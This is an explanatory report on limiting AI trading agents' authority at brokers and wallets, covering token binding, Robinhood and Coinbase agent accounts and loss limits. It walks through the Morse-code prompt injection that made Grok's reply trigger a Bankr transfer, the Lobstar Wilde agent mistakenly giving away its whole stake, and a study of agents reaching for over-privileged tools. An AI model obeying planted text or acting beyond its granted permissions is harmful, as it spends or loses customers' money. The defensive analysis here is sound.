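2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement with the private key and attaches the public key. The authorisation server ties the token to a fingerprint of that public key.
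3. With each later request, the application signs a fresh statement that includes the time, a unique number, the web address it is calling and a hash of the token.
4. The trading server checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the token's fingerprint. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature.

Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 applies to OAuth, does the same job when the two computers set up their encrypted connection. The application presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server ties the token to that certificate, and the trading server rejects the token if the connection uses a different certificate.

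The secret in an exchange API key also signs requests, so 3Commas' customers already had something a little like DPoP or mutual TLS. But the customer typically has to copy that secret from the exchange to the bot service, whereas the private key in those schemes never has to leave the application.

The protection depends on where the application keeps that key. If 3Commas had stored its private keys beside the tokens, a thief could have taken both. In November 2022 the company began moving customers' secrets to a separate system called Sign Center, and said they would never leave it. Such a system makes keys harder to copy, but an intruder who can send it requests may be able to use the keys without copying them.

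Bitfinex also advises customers to restrict each key to fixed internet addresses, which India's rules for retail trading software require. This would probably not have stopped the first wave of thefts, because the thieves loaded stolen keys into their own 3Commas accounts, so their orders reached the exchanges from 3Commas' addresses.

### When the legitimate agent places the bad order

None of these defences helps if a planted post tricks the customer's own agent into offering $0.50 each for the 20,000 coins. The agent's access token is a few minutes old, its refresh token has rotated on schedule, and its DPoP signature is genuine. The exchange therefore accepts the order, and the customer loses the same $8,000. A DPoP signature does not cover the price and quantity. Even if it did, it would not reveal a problem, because the agent chose them itself.

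Bitfinex warns that an agent may also store planted instructions and act on them in later sessions. It recommends keeping agents away from thinly traded assets, capping how much they can trade in a session and pausing them after abnormal losses. These are good limits for a misled agent, but Bitfinex wants them imposed at the agent level, which a thief with a stolen credential can bypass. The exchange would have to enforce them to stop both the misled agent and the thief. If it let the credential trade only a short list of heavily traded coins, it would refuse the $0.50 order whoever sent it. If it instead capped total purchases at $500, the account would get 1,000 coins worth $100, and the customer would lose $400.

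## Separate accounts for agents at Robinhood and Coinbase

Robinhood and Coinbase let a customer open a separate account or portfolio for an AI agent and choose how much money to put in it. This separate account caps total purchases. If it holds $500 and cannot borrow, the broker will refuse an order for $600, whoever sends it. The broker does not need a special OAuth scope to enforce this cap, and customers already understand what an account balance is.

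But the deposit does not limit what the agent can read, and if the account allows borrowing, the customer may lose more than the deposit.

### Connecting an outside agent to Robinhood

Robinhood, a US broker with nearly 30 million customers, launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. At first, customers had to bring an agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the steps:

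1. The customer adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to the agent's application.
2. The application sends the customer to Robinhood to log in and approve the connection, which only works on a desktop computer.
3. Robinhood prompts the customer to open an agentic account. The customer must already have an ordinary individual account in good standing.
4. The customer moves money into the new account and tells the agent what to do.

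*Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide from FinAgent Orchestration, shows that the login is an OAuth grant with the usual authorisation URL and code. FinAgent Orchestration is a separate project that links agents to Robinhood. It has its own switch for live trading, so connecting an account does not by itself let an agent trade.

The agent can read data from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in the agentic account. If it tried to place an order in another account by mistake, the order would fail. At CrossTrade, by contrast, a trade token works in every account the customer has connected.

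In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed separate tools for simulating a stock order to check for warnings, placing an order and cancelling it. Most of the others fetched quotes, positions and past orders. Robinhood (2026) also promised a push notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent. Like CrossTrade's account controls, these features come too late to stop the first bad trade.

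A separate account can bring the granted authority much closer to the intended authority. If the earlier customer, who had $20,000 in cash and wanted $100 of one share, deposits $100 in a new agentic account, the agent can spend only that $100 and has no existing shares to sell. It could still buy the wrong share, or buy the right one before the price has fallen.

A separate account works less well for standing instructions. In one of Robinhood's sample prompts, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a fictional stock every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The prompt has no total or end date. A customer who expects twenty such days has to deposit $2,000 in advance, and the agent can then spend all of it on the first day.

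### How the product grew

Agentic Trading began with stocks only. On 19 June Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that over 50,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and were trading "equities and options". By early July the number was above 70,000, but The Information reported that customers mostly used the accounts to experiment. Some used their agents mainly for research, and others set several agents against each other to compare results.

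On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up in the app without connecting outside software. The customer names an agent, opens an agentic account for it and picks a model. Roberts (2026) saw a demonstration that offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all customers would get access that week, but Robinhood said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

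Robinhood also announced Loops, which are standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, and Agent Apps, which provide the agent with extra data for a fee. One app, which costs $8 a month, tracks social media posts about thousands of stocks. If it passes the original posts to the agent, anyone could attempt prompt injection by posting about one of those stocks.

By November, agents could also trade crypto. Finder, a comparison site, reported from Robinhood's documentation that agents could place long orders (buying an asset rather than selling a borrowed one) in stocks, options and crypto. They could not combine several options in one order, transfer crypto out, or lend or stake it. Crypto trading required a linked crypto account and was unavailable in some states, including New York. By then, about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, with trades totalling more than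 $1.6 billion.

Some reports exaggerate how much agents trade. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day in late September. Robinhood said that agents used its tools that often, and tool use includes checking prices and balances. That is about 200 tool calls a day for each of the 150,000 customers who had agentic accounts at the time. If all 30 million calls had been trades of $100, they would have come to $3 billion in a day, nearly twice the total Finder gives for all trading since launch.

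### Approval for each trade

At launch, whether an agent asked for approval before trading depended largely on the agent. Robinhood said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and warned that an agent told to act without approval could do so. An agent could place an order without first using the tool that simulates one, so a model that misread its instructions or followed text planted by an attacker could skip the preview.

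Robinhood has since added a setting called Trade Approvals. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release says that when the setting is on, the agent must show each trade to the customer and get confirmation before submitting it. When it is off, the agent may submit trades without review. The agreement also warned that the setting was unfinished and might not work, and the public terms may differ.

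The approval setting is on by default for in-app agents, but customers can turn it off, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported. According to Finder, Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents in November, and not every customer had the setting. This seems to be in the wrong order, because Robinhood knows much less about software it didn't choose.

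Approval is a good defence against a planted instruction to buy an obscure stock, since the customer will probably notice an unfamiliar name. It is less effective against repeated orders, because an agent's second request to buy $100 of the right share looks just like the first, and the customer has to remember wanting only one. Approval also depends on customers reading the requests, which researchers have tested.

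Approvals also conflict with how Robinhood markets its agents. The company suggests that a Loop could look for opportunities while the customer sleeps, but the Loop could trade on them only with approvals off. A middle setting would help, such as requiring approval only for orders over $200 or for shares the customer has never owned. Robinhood's product page doesn't mention one.

Turning approvals back on or pausing the agent stops new orders but, under the test agreement, does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received.

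### Coinbase for Agents

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar product, Coinbase for Agents, on 11 June 2026. It lets an agent trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else), and the company planned to add stocks and prediction markets.

A Coinbase customer can confine the agent to an isolated portfolio, where it can't see or use the customer's other holdings, or let it use the main account, which offers no separation. The isolated portfolio is stricter than Robinhood's agentic account because it limits reading as well as trading.

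Reports conflict on whether customers could set spending limits at launch, partly because of Coinbase's own launch post. Coinbase opens the post by promising that the agent will act "within limits you control", but says further down that customers will "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size, a spending limit and rules on what the agent can interact with. These limits therefore did not exist at launch, and the only cap on amounts was the balance of the portfolio or account the customer had chosen. Coinbase compares the arrangement to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, which is fair for an isolated portfolio but not for the main account.

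Coinbase advertised that agents could "trade and pay", but it had not yet added support for x402, its protocol for payments by software. The company says payments go through its usual transaction monitoring. Such monitoring looks for crime, so it would not catch an ordinary payment that the customer didn't want.

The launch post is also unclear about credentials. It says an agent can connect through MCP with a single login and no API key, but then tells customers to create an API key. It says a remote MCP server with an ordinary Coinbase sign-in is coming soon, so many early users probably connected with a key. That makes an isolated portfolio especially useful, provided the key works only for that portfolio, because a thief who copied the key couldn't reach the rest of the customer's money.

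Coinbase's older OAuth interface let a customer cap the amount an app could send. With a cap of $50, Coinbase would refuse an app's attempt to send $500, even if the account held enough money. The cap was part of the permission itself, so the customer did not have to move money into a separate portfolio first.

However, a cap on sending does not limit trading, so even a cap of zero would not have stopped the 3Commas thefts. An isolated portfolio would have limited each victim's loss to the money in it. The best arrangement would be a small isolated portfolio with a cap on what the agent can send from it. Robinhood has something like this for its Agentic Credit Card, which launched alongside Agentic Trading. The agent gets its own virtual card number, and only the customer can set the spending limit.

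### Whether the deposit limits the loss

Robinhood says that an agent "only has access to the funds you deposit" in the agentic account. A customer can't lose more than the deposit when the agent buys shares with cash or buys crypto outright, though this is not necessarily true of other trades. For example, if a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent spends it all on shares, the most the customer can lose is $2,000, because the shares can't fall below zero.

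The agent can lose the account's entire balance, not just the original deposit. If it turns the $2,000 into $5,000, it can then lose all $5,000. Each top-up after a loss also raises the amount the agent can lose.

A customer who borrows to buy shares can lose more than the deposit. US rules generally let a customer with a margin account borrow half the price of a share purchase, so $2,000 can buy $4,000 of stock. A fall of 50% then wipes out the deposit. The broker will usually sell the shares well before that, but it may not get the chance if bad news comes out overnight. If the stock opens 60% lower, the shares are worth $1,600 and the customer still owes $2,000. Selling the shares at that price leaves the customer with none of the deposit and a debt of $400, plus interest.

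Agentic accounts can probably use margin. The employee test agreement warns customers who open an agentic account as a margin account that they could lose more than their initial investment. Robinhood's launch announcement and support page neither offer margin to agents nor rule it out, and the terms for the public could be stricter than the test agreement. 卜 reported in *睡着觉也能炒股*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Robinhood announced intraday margin of up to four times at its September event. Robinhood has not said that agents can use it. If they could, $2,000 would buy $8,000 of stock, and a 30% fall would leave the customer owing $400.

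Options make a total loss much more likely, though the limit on losses may still hold. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price until a certain date. An agent that spends $2,000 on calls loses all of it if the share is below that price when the options expire, even if the share hasn't fallen. A seller of options can lose more than they cost, but a buyer can't, and Finder's description of long orders suggests that agents are only allowed to buy them.

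Losses on futures could exceed the customer's deposit. If an agent bought one Micro E-mini S&P 500 contract, which is worth $5 a point, a 400-point fall in the index would wipe out a $2,000 deposit, and the customer would owe any further loss. Robinhood's agents could not trade futures as of November. Finder notes that Webull, a rival broker, offers futures to customers' agents.

Coinbase enabled derivatives for agents from the start. If an agent used $2,000 to hold a position of $20,000, a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. An exchange normally closes such a position before then. Whether the customer could end up in debt depends on the contract and how fast the price moves. Coinbase didn't say in its launch post whether an agent may trade derivatives from an isolated portfolio.

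| What the agent does with $2,000 | Size of the position | What wipes out the deposit | Can the loss exceed $2,000? | Open to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares or crypto with cash | $2,000 | A fall of 100% | No | Yes |
| Buys shares with half the price borrowed | $4,000 | A fall of 50% | Yes | Probably, at Robinhood |
| Buys call options | Varies | The share ends below the set price | No | Yes, at Robinhood |
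| Buys derivatives at ten times the deposit | $20,000 | A fall of 10% | Possibly | Not futures at Robinhood; derivatives at Coinbase, though it gives no leverage figure |

The customer may also have to pay taxes with money from outside the account. Suppose the agent makes $3,000 in short-term gains by the end of December, then loses the whole $5,000 in January. A US customer who pays tax at 24% still owes $720 on the gains. The January loss will reduce later tax bills, which should make up for much of the $720, but the customer has to pay it first. Some tax rules also treat the customer's accounts as one. If the customer sells a share at a loss in the main account and the agent buys the same share within 30 days, the customer generally can't deduct that loss yet.

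The claim is therefore nearly true for a cash account that holds only shares. A customer who wants to rely on it should open the agentic account without margin.

### Read access to every account

An agent with permission to trade $2,000 at Robinhood may also be able to see $200,000 held in the user's other accounts. Robinhood says an outside agent can see every account and its number, all positions and balances, all transactions and past orders, and all watchlists.

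Some tasks require an agent to see more than its own account. In one of Robinhood's launch examples, an investor's agent checks a portfolio for too much exposure to one sector, which it would get wrong if it saw only its own small account. But an agent that buys $100 of one share when it falls needs only the share's price and the cash available in the agentic account. Under least privilege, it should not see a retirement account, and there is little reason for either agent to see full account numbers.

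The deposit doesn't limit the harm from a leak. Planted text could trick an agent that also has web access into sending the customer's balances and recent trades to a stranger. A fraudster who knew a customer's account number and last three trades could convincingly impersonate Robinhood's support team on the phone. Even if nothing goes wrong, the agent's provider receives the data. Robinhood warns that the data then leaves its "security environment" and comes under the provider's terms.

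Data from in-app agents may be better protected after it leaves the platform. In the employee test, Robinhood's contract with Anthropic, which supplied the model, banned training on customers' data. 卜 reports that Robinhood's agreements with the AI companies bar them from retaining data. The model still receives the data, which in the test included account numbers and order histories.

PolicyLayer's *Robinhood let AI agents trade real money* adds that Robinhood offers no read-only connection, so a customer who approves an agent also approves trading. Customers who only want research can get close to a read-only agent by leaving the agentic account empty, since Finder lists the minimum deposit as $0. But customers who want an agent to trade without reading their other accounts have no similar workaround.

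Robinhood limits agents more strictly on its credit card. By default, an agent with a virtual card has no access to the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account information. The trading product could have the same default, and customers who want a full portfolio review could tick a box on the consent screen to add their other accounts.

### Limits on order size and frequency

PolicyLayer's main criticism is that Robinhood sets no cap on the size of an agent's orders, no daily cap and no list of permitted stocks. PolicyLayer has a commercial interest because it sells a service that adds those limits. It published the criticism in mid-2026, before Robinhood had in-app agents.

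Robinhood's own pages largely support the claim for that period. Its support pages described a separate account, previews and notifications, but no caps. Its product page from October lists a dedicated account, trade approvals and a way to monitor outside agents in the app, but doesn't mention a cap on the size or frequency of orders.

Press reports suggest that this has partly changed. Roberts wrote that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time, and 卜 described a similar limit. 卜's report closely follows Roberts's in places, so it may not be independent. Robinhood's announcement says only that an agent trades within "limits you set". In-app agents therefore probably have a limit per trade, but there is no good evidence that outside agents do. Neither report mentions a limit on the number of trades.

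A limit on each trade does little by itself. The employee test agreement allowed automations to run as often as every minute. If an agent with a $100 limit per trade misreads the sample prompt and treats every minute below the trigger price as a new drop, it will spend the whole $2,000 deposit in twenty minutes. A daily cap of $100 would stop it after one purchase.

Frequent trading can also lose money when prices don't move. Suppose buying and then selling a coin costs 0.5% of the amount traded, because the buying price is slightly above the selling price. An agent that starts with $2,000 and does this with its whole balance 100 times is left with $2,000 × 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about $1,212. At one order a minute, it would lose the other $788 in under three and a half hours. A customer with approvals on would surely stop this after a few requests, but a customer with approvals off would have to notice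 the notifications to stop it.

Robinhood refuses trades outside the agentic account, and a broker will generally refuse an order that the account can't fund, so PolicyLayer is wrong to say that nothing on Robinhood's side stops a bad order. US brokers also have pre-trade controls, but these mostly protect the broker and the market, and an unwanted $2,000 purchase would easily pass them.

PolicyLayer's remedy is to route the agent's requests through its own server, which checks each order against the customer's rules. For example, a customer could cap every trade at $500 and allow only three named securities. Like a scope check, this check does not depend on the model. But the rules apply only to orders sent through PolicyLayer's server, so a thief with a token that Robinhood accepts directly could bypass them. If PolicyLayer stores its customers' credentials, it also becomes a target, as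 3Commas did. Robinhood could enforce the same rules for every order without adding another company.

### Who bears the loss

Robinhood states in its disclosures that the customer assumes "all risk" for an agent's orders and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. PYMNTS notes that this applies even when approvals are off. Robinhood also warns that agents can misread instructions and may be hard to stop in real time.

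Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it compares acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an outside agent that the customer chose. It is much weaker for an in-app agent, because Robinhood picks which models to offer, builds the tools they use and sells them data, and because the agent can place orders itself, unlike a friend giving advice. The same disclaimers nevertheless appear on the page that advertises the in-app agents. Coinbase, by contrast, uses a registered investment adviser to offer Coinbase Advisor, a separate in-app product that gives recommendations.

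The employee test agreement goes further than the public disclosures by making the user responsible if the agent's orders amount to market manipulation, whether or not the user intended it. If the public terms include the same provision, a customer with $2,000 in an agentic account could face legal costs far above that amount. It is uncertain how enforceable such terms are. Members of Congress have asked the US securities regulator how it oversees agentic trading.

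A dispute would also depend on what the customer told the agent. Robinhood says its support team can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare it with what the agent did. That is plausible for in-app agents, since Robinhood logged the prompts in its employee test. With an outside agent, the conversation happens in another company's application, and Robinhood's MCP server normally receives only the tool calls. Robinhood could then have a record that the agent bought $2,000 of a stock, but no record that the customer had asked for $100.

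## Two wrong transfers: the Grok and Bankr theft and the Lobstar Wilde error

A separate account caps an agent's losses only if its owner controls what goes into it. In 2026 two AI agents each sent away cryptocurrency with a paper value of at least $150,000. Strangers had already changed both agents' wallets by sending tokens to them. On 22 February an agent called Lobstar Wilde made one of the transfers by mistake. On 4 May a thief used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to take coins from a wallet attached to Grok's account on X.

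Neither transfer used an OAuth grant. No customer had approved a list of scopes, and no server compared a scope with the request.

### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr is a service that trades, sends and launches cryptocurrency tokens from instructions posted on X. When an X account first interacts with its bot, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for that account. Grok's account got a wallet this way, but nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

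ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr's bot launched it. Other users then prompted Grok into launching 16 more. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that DRB's market value peaked above $30 million and that Grok's wallet had collected over half a million dollars in fees.

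The Block reported no loss in the March 2025 episode, and the wallet had gained money. But Bankr's anonymous founder, known as Deployer, was worried about what might happen next. He said Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", and Bankr's bot stopped responding to Grok.

### The theft of 4 May 2026

Bankr later rewrote its agent, and the new version lacked the block on Grok's replies. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft that followed:

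1. The thief sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that reportedly widened what the wallet could do.
2. He posted a message on X that contained Morse code, for Grok to translate.
3. Grok's public reply gave the message in plain English and tagged Bankr's bot. The reply now read as an order to send tokens.
4. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the thief's address.

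The thief moved the coins to a second wallet, sold them and deleted his X account within minutes. This also removed the original post, so the Morse code detail depends on what other people posted at the time. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* adds that Grok's account confirmed the attack. This is weak evidence because a chatbot writes the account's posts and may have repeated what other users were saying. The transfer itself is recorded on a public blockchain, so there is little doubt that it happened.

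Bankr said afterwards that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that Bankr doesn't hold the keys. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes this but also reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Both may be true if another company stores the keys and Bankr's software can request a signature. But the statement leaves out the weakness that mattered, which is that the thief only had to influence one of Grok's replies and never controlled its X account.

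### Permission gained without the owner's consent

According to MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), Grok's wallet had limited ability to make transfers by itself before the gift. The membership token enabled transfers, coin swaps and Bankr's other functions. CryptoSlate more cautiously treats the membership as only part of the explanation.

If the membership did work this way, the design was a serious mistake. Anyone can send a token to a public blockchain address, generally without the recipient's approval, so when a service treats holding a token as proof of entitlement, a stranger can give someone else's wallet new powers. This had already happened in March 2025, when an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a coin. Grok's wallet had too few, so somebody from Bankr's community sent the rest.

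OAuth handles this much better, because only the customer can approve a wider scope. Bankr could have done the same by leaving a new membership inactive until the owner logged in and activated it. Since nobody at xAI was managing the wallet, Grok's membership would presumably have stayed inactive.

The lack of an owner also makes it hard to say what authority was intended. Nobody had asked Grok to hold money or pay anyone, so under least privilege the wallet would have had no permission to send anything.

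### How much the thief took and returned

Reports value the stolen coins at between $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto gives both a rough figure of $150,000 and a value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. DRB traded so thinly that the thief probably couldn't have sold 3 billion coins for the full quoted price.

Accounts of the return also differ. Deployer said the thief had returned 80% and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. MEXC reports that Grok's wallet got everything back, converted into two other cryptocurrencies, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) says only that funds were "returned or converted". The 80% figure is the most likely, because the DRB Task Force also uses it, even though that group disputes Bankr's version of events. The remaining 20% of $174,000 would be about $35,000.

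Some reports describe the coins the thief kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The task force calls the whole incident theft and says he offered to return 80% only after community members had identified him. If so, the recovery owed more to his carelessness about hiding his identity than to any safeguard.

### The Lobstar Wilde error

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, made Lobstar Wilde, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he says that for weeks the agent could read and write but had no access to money. Then, in one week, he gave it a wallet with $50,000, an X account, several API keys and access to trading software, and told it to have fun.

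Strangers soon launched a coin in the agent's name. They assigned the trading fees to its wallet and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent took to buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this coin and sending it to people who begged for money on X. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) dates the error to 22 February, within three days of the agent going live. By Pash's account, it happened like this:

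1. One tool call had a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request containing that conversation, so Pash had to start a new session.
2. The new session loaded the agent's files, which described its personality and tools. They didn't mention the 5% stake, which only the old conversation had recorded.
3. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old chats. It picked up the habit of tipping strangers but not the wallet's balance.
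4. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. This was worth about $320, and the agent bought roughly $300 of its coin to send him.
5. The agent checked the balance only after the purchase. It found about 52 million coins, treated them all as the ones it had just bought, and sent the lot.

OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of memory loss. When a conversation grows too long, it prompts the model to save important facts to disk before the program summarises the older messages. But this step does not happen if there is a crash.

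Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* suggests a simpler mistake, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 coins but sent 52,439,000. The amounts fit quite well, since 52,439 coins would have been worth about $250. However, the mistaken amount would have had to match the wallet's entire holding by coincidence, so Pash's explanation is more convincing.

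A better program could have avoided the error by taking the number of coins from the purchase receipt, or by checking the balance before and after buying and sending the difference. Even a crude price check would have worked, because at Pash's valuation the agent sent about 1,500 times as much as $300 could buy.

Pash puts the loss at about $450,000, while Finder and Finance Magnates put it at about $250,000. Both figures are higher than what anyone could have got for the coins. The recipient reportedly sold only about $40,000 worth because there were few buyers.

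There's no sign that he returned anything. pashpashpash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, but this seems to have come from fees on the trading that the publicity attracted, so it shouldn't count as a recovery. The lost stake had cost Pash nothing, though. The agent had spent about $300 of his money, which it was going to give away anyway.

The $50,000 deposit still did not limit the loss, because strangers could add coins to the wallet and the agent could then give away several times what Pash had put in.

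### Which controls would have stopped the transfers

The table assumes that the wallet service enforces each control, so that the model's output can't override it. The $500 cap is an example.

| Control | Grok's wallet | Lobstar Wilde's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to send | Stops the transfer, but the thief might use a swap instead | Stops the transfer and every intended tip |
| Cap of $500 per transfer | Cuts the loss to $500 per command | Stops the transfer and allows the tip |
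| List of permitted payees | Stops the transfer | Stops the transfer and the tip |
| Approval by a person | Stops the transfer if there is someone to ask | Probably stops the transfer |

Grok's wallet did not need to make payments, so removing its permission to send was the obvious choice. To prevent theft, Bankr would also have had to block swaps, because the 3Commas thieves took money through trades alone.

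A cap alone would have worked less well. With a limit of $500 per transfer, the thief would have needed 348 commands to take $174,000, and he might have managed many of them because each required only another post. A daily total would have stopped him sooner. The same $500 cap is close to ideal for Lobstar Wilde, because it would have allowed the $300 tip and refused the 52 million coins, even if the wallet service had used the lowest reported price. The cap would have to be in dollars, because a limit on the number of coins means little when the price keeps changing.

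A list of approved payees would have blocked the transfer to the thief's address. Such a list suits an agent that pays the same few people, but not one whose purpose is to tip strangers.

How well an approval step prevents wrong transfers depends on who gives the approval. If Bankr had sent the request to Grok's X account, the thief could have tried to trick Grok into approving it. Pash could have approved transfers himself, and he'd surely have noticed one marked "$450,000", though he might have missed one that showed only the number of coins.

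CryptoSlate also recommends limits on spending per session. Such a limit might not have constrained Lobstar Wilde, whose error came straight after a new session began, because a count that restarts with each session would have given the agent a fresh allowance. The wallet service could have kept the count instead, so that it carried over between sessions.

After the theft, Bankr restored and strengthened its block on Grok. It also pointed owners to optional controls, such as restricting API keys to certain IP addresses and limiting each key's permissions. Neither would have stopped the theft, because the command arrived as a post on X. A third option, which turns off commands from X replies, would have stopped it, but an owner has to switch it on. Safer defaults would have protected Grok's wallet, which had nobody to change the setting.

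### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because a party without that authority steered it into doing so. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing file. A user who couldn't write there ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for some output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the file.

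The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user could. Bankr's bot made much the same mistake. It checked that Grok's account could spend from Grok's wallet, but did not account for the fact that Grok was answering a stranger. Grok was the deputy in this case, although it had only translated some text, which is normal for a chatbot.

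CryptoSlate lists checks on Grok's side that might have helped, such as removing anything that looks like a command from its replies. These would be hard to rely on because xAI would have to know about every bot on X that treats posts as commands, and what each bot's commands look like.

Unlike the Grok and Bankr theft, the Lobstar Wilde transfer was the agent's own error. The stranger may have invented the sick uncle, but he asked for only 4 SOL, and the agent's maker allowed it to give small sums to people who begged. The agent sent more than he asked for without anyone manipulating it into doing so.

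### Carrying identities through a chain of agents

One proposed remedy for confused deputies is to make each request show whose authority it uses and which program is using it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) objects that services often can't tell an agent's actions from the user's own. South wants agents to prove that they are acting on a user's behalf while remaining identifiable as separate parties.

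An existing OAuth standard, RFC 8693, can do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020, and it describes token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. For example, a customer's assistant might pass an order for $100 of shares to a second agent that specialises in trading.

1. The customer has already approved the assistant, which holds a token with read and trade scopes.
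2. The trading agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. The "subject token" represents the customer, and the "actor token" identifies the trading agent. It asks for a new token with only the trade scope, for use at the broker's order server.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this customer. The customer's token can include a "may_act" claim that names the permitted agent. (A claim is a labelled statement inside a token.)
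4. If the server agrees, it issues a token whose subject is still the customer. An added "act" claim, the actor claim, names the trading agent.
5. The broker's server checks the new token and can record both names next to the order.

If the trading agent hands the order to a third agent, the third agent can make another token exchange. The new actor claim then names the third agent and contains the earlier actor claim, so the token records the chain of delegation.

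The actor token is optional. Without it, the server can issue a token that names only the customer, so the broker can't tell the agent from the person. The standard calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, where the token names both. An authorisation server has to use delegation to provide the benefits that South describes.

Delegation would make some disputes easier to settle. If three agents can trade for one customer, the broker could see which one placed a bad order and block only that agent. Token exchange also suits MCP servers, which are not allowed to forward an agent's token to the broker behind them and so need a separate one. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not fully standardised how a server should log in to the services behind it.

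Token exchange might have stopped the Grok theft, but only if Bankr had required a token before acting on a public post and Grok's software had requested that token on behalf of the person who prompted the reply. The token would have named the thief as the subject and Grok as the actor. Bankr could then have refused the transfer because the thief had no right to spend from Grok's wallet. If Grok's software had instead used Grok's own credential for every reply, the token would have been valid for the wallet and the theft would have gone ahead.

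Bankr could have got part of this protection without OAuth. Replies on X are public, so its bot could have checked whose post Grok was answering.

### What token exchange does not fix

Token exchange records who delegated authority to whom, but not the source of the information an agent acts on. Suppose the customer's assistant uses a research agent that has only a read scope. The research agent reads a forum post containing a prompt injection that recommends a thinly traded stock. The read scope prevents it from placing an order, as intended, but it can still include the recommendation in its report. The trading agent may then buy the stock with a valid token. That token correctly names the customer and the trading agent, but it doesn't identify the person who wrote the post.

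The Grok theft worked similarly, because Grok produced only text and Bankr made the transfer. Giving each agent a narrow scope is still worthwhile, but any agent that can write to another agent can influence how that agent uses its permissions.

An OAuth token that correctly named Pash as the owner and Lobstar Wilde as the agent wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending 52 million coins either.

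The history in the token is also of limited use for blocking orders. Under RFC 8693, servers must base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A broker that distrusts the research agent would therefore break the standard if it rejected an order because that agent appears earlier in the chain. The authorisation server would have to refuse the token exchange instead.

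The standard also doesn't require permissions to narrow along the chain. An agent can ask for a narrower scope, but the authorisation server's policy determines what it gets. South lists the lack of clear rules for narrowing scope as a risk when agents delegate to other agents. If every token exchange copies the full trade scope, the last agent in the chain can spend as much as the first.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still, because an authorisation server can exchange a token only if it can verify the token and trusts the issuer. Those conditions are simple to meet inside one broker, but the Grok theft involved xAI's chatbot, a post on X and Bankr's wallet service. South says that existing OAuth frameworks work well within a single trust domain but may fall short across several.

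Revocation can also fail along the chain. RFC 8693 lets implementers decide whether cancelling the original token also cancels the tokens that agents obtained with it. A trading agent may therefore still be able to place orders after the user disconnects the assistant, until the agent's own token expires.

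## Experiments that fit an agent's permissions to its task

Lobstar Wilde needed to give away about $300, but its permissions let it give away everything in its wallet. Several research groups have measured similar gaps between the permissions agents need and those they have, and some have built systems that work out which permissions a task needs and refuse the rest. Most of the tests use office software, with some banking tasks and very little trading, so the results apply only partly to brokers.

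### Agents that pick stronger tools than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents limit themselves to lower privileges when they have a choice. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, three with modest permissions and three with wider ones. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the company database. Two language models and a team of human reviewers confirmed that any of the six tools can finish the task. The researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see how agents would react.

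An agent failed the test if it used a stronger tool before it had tried all three weaker ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

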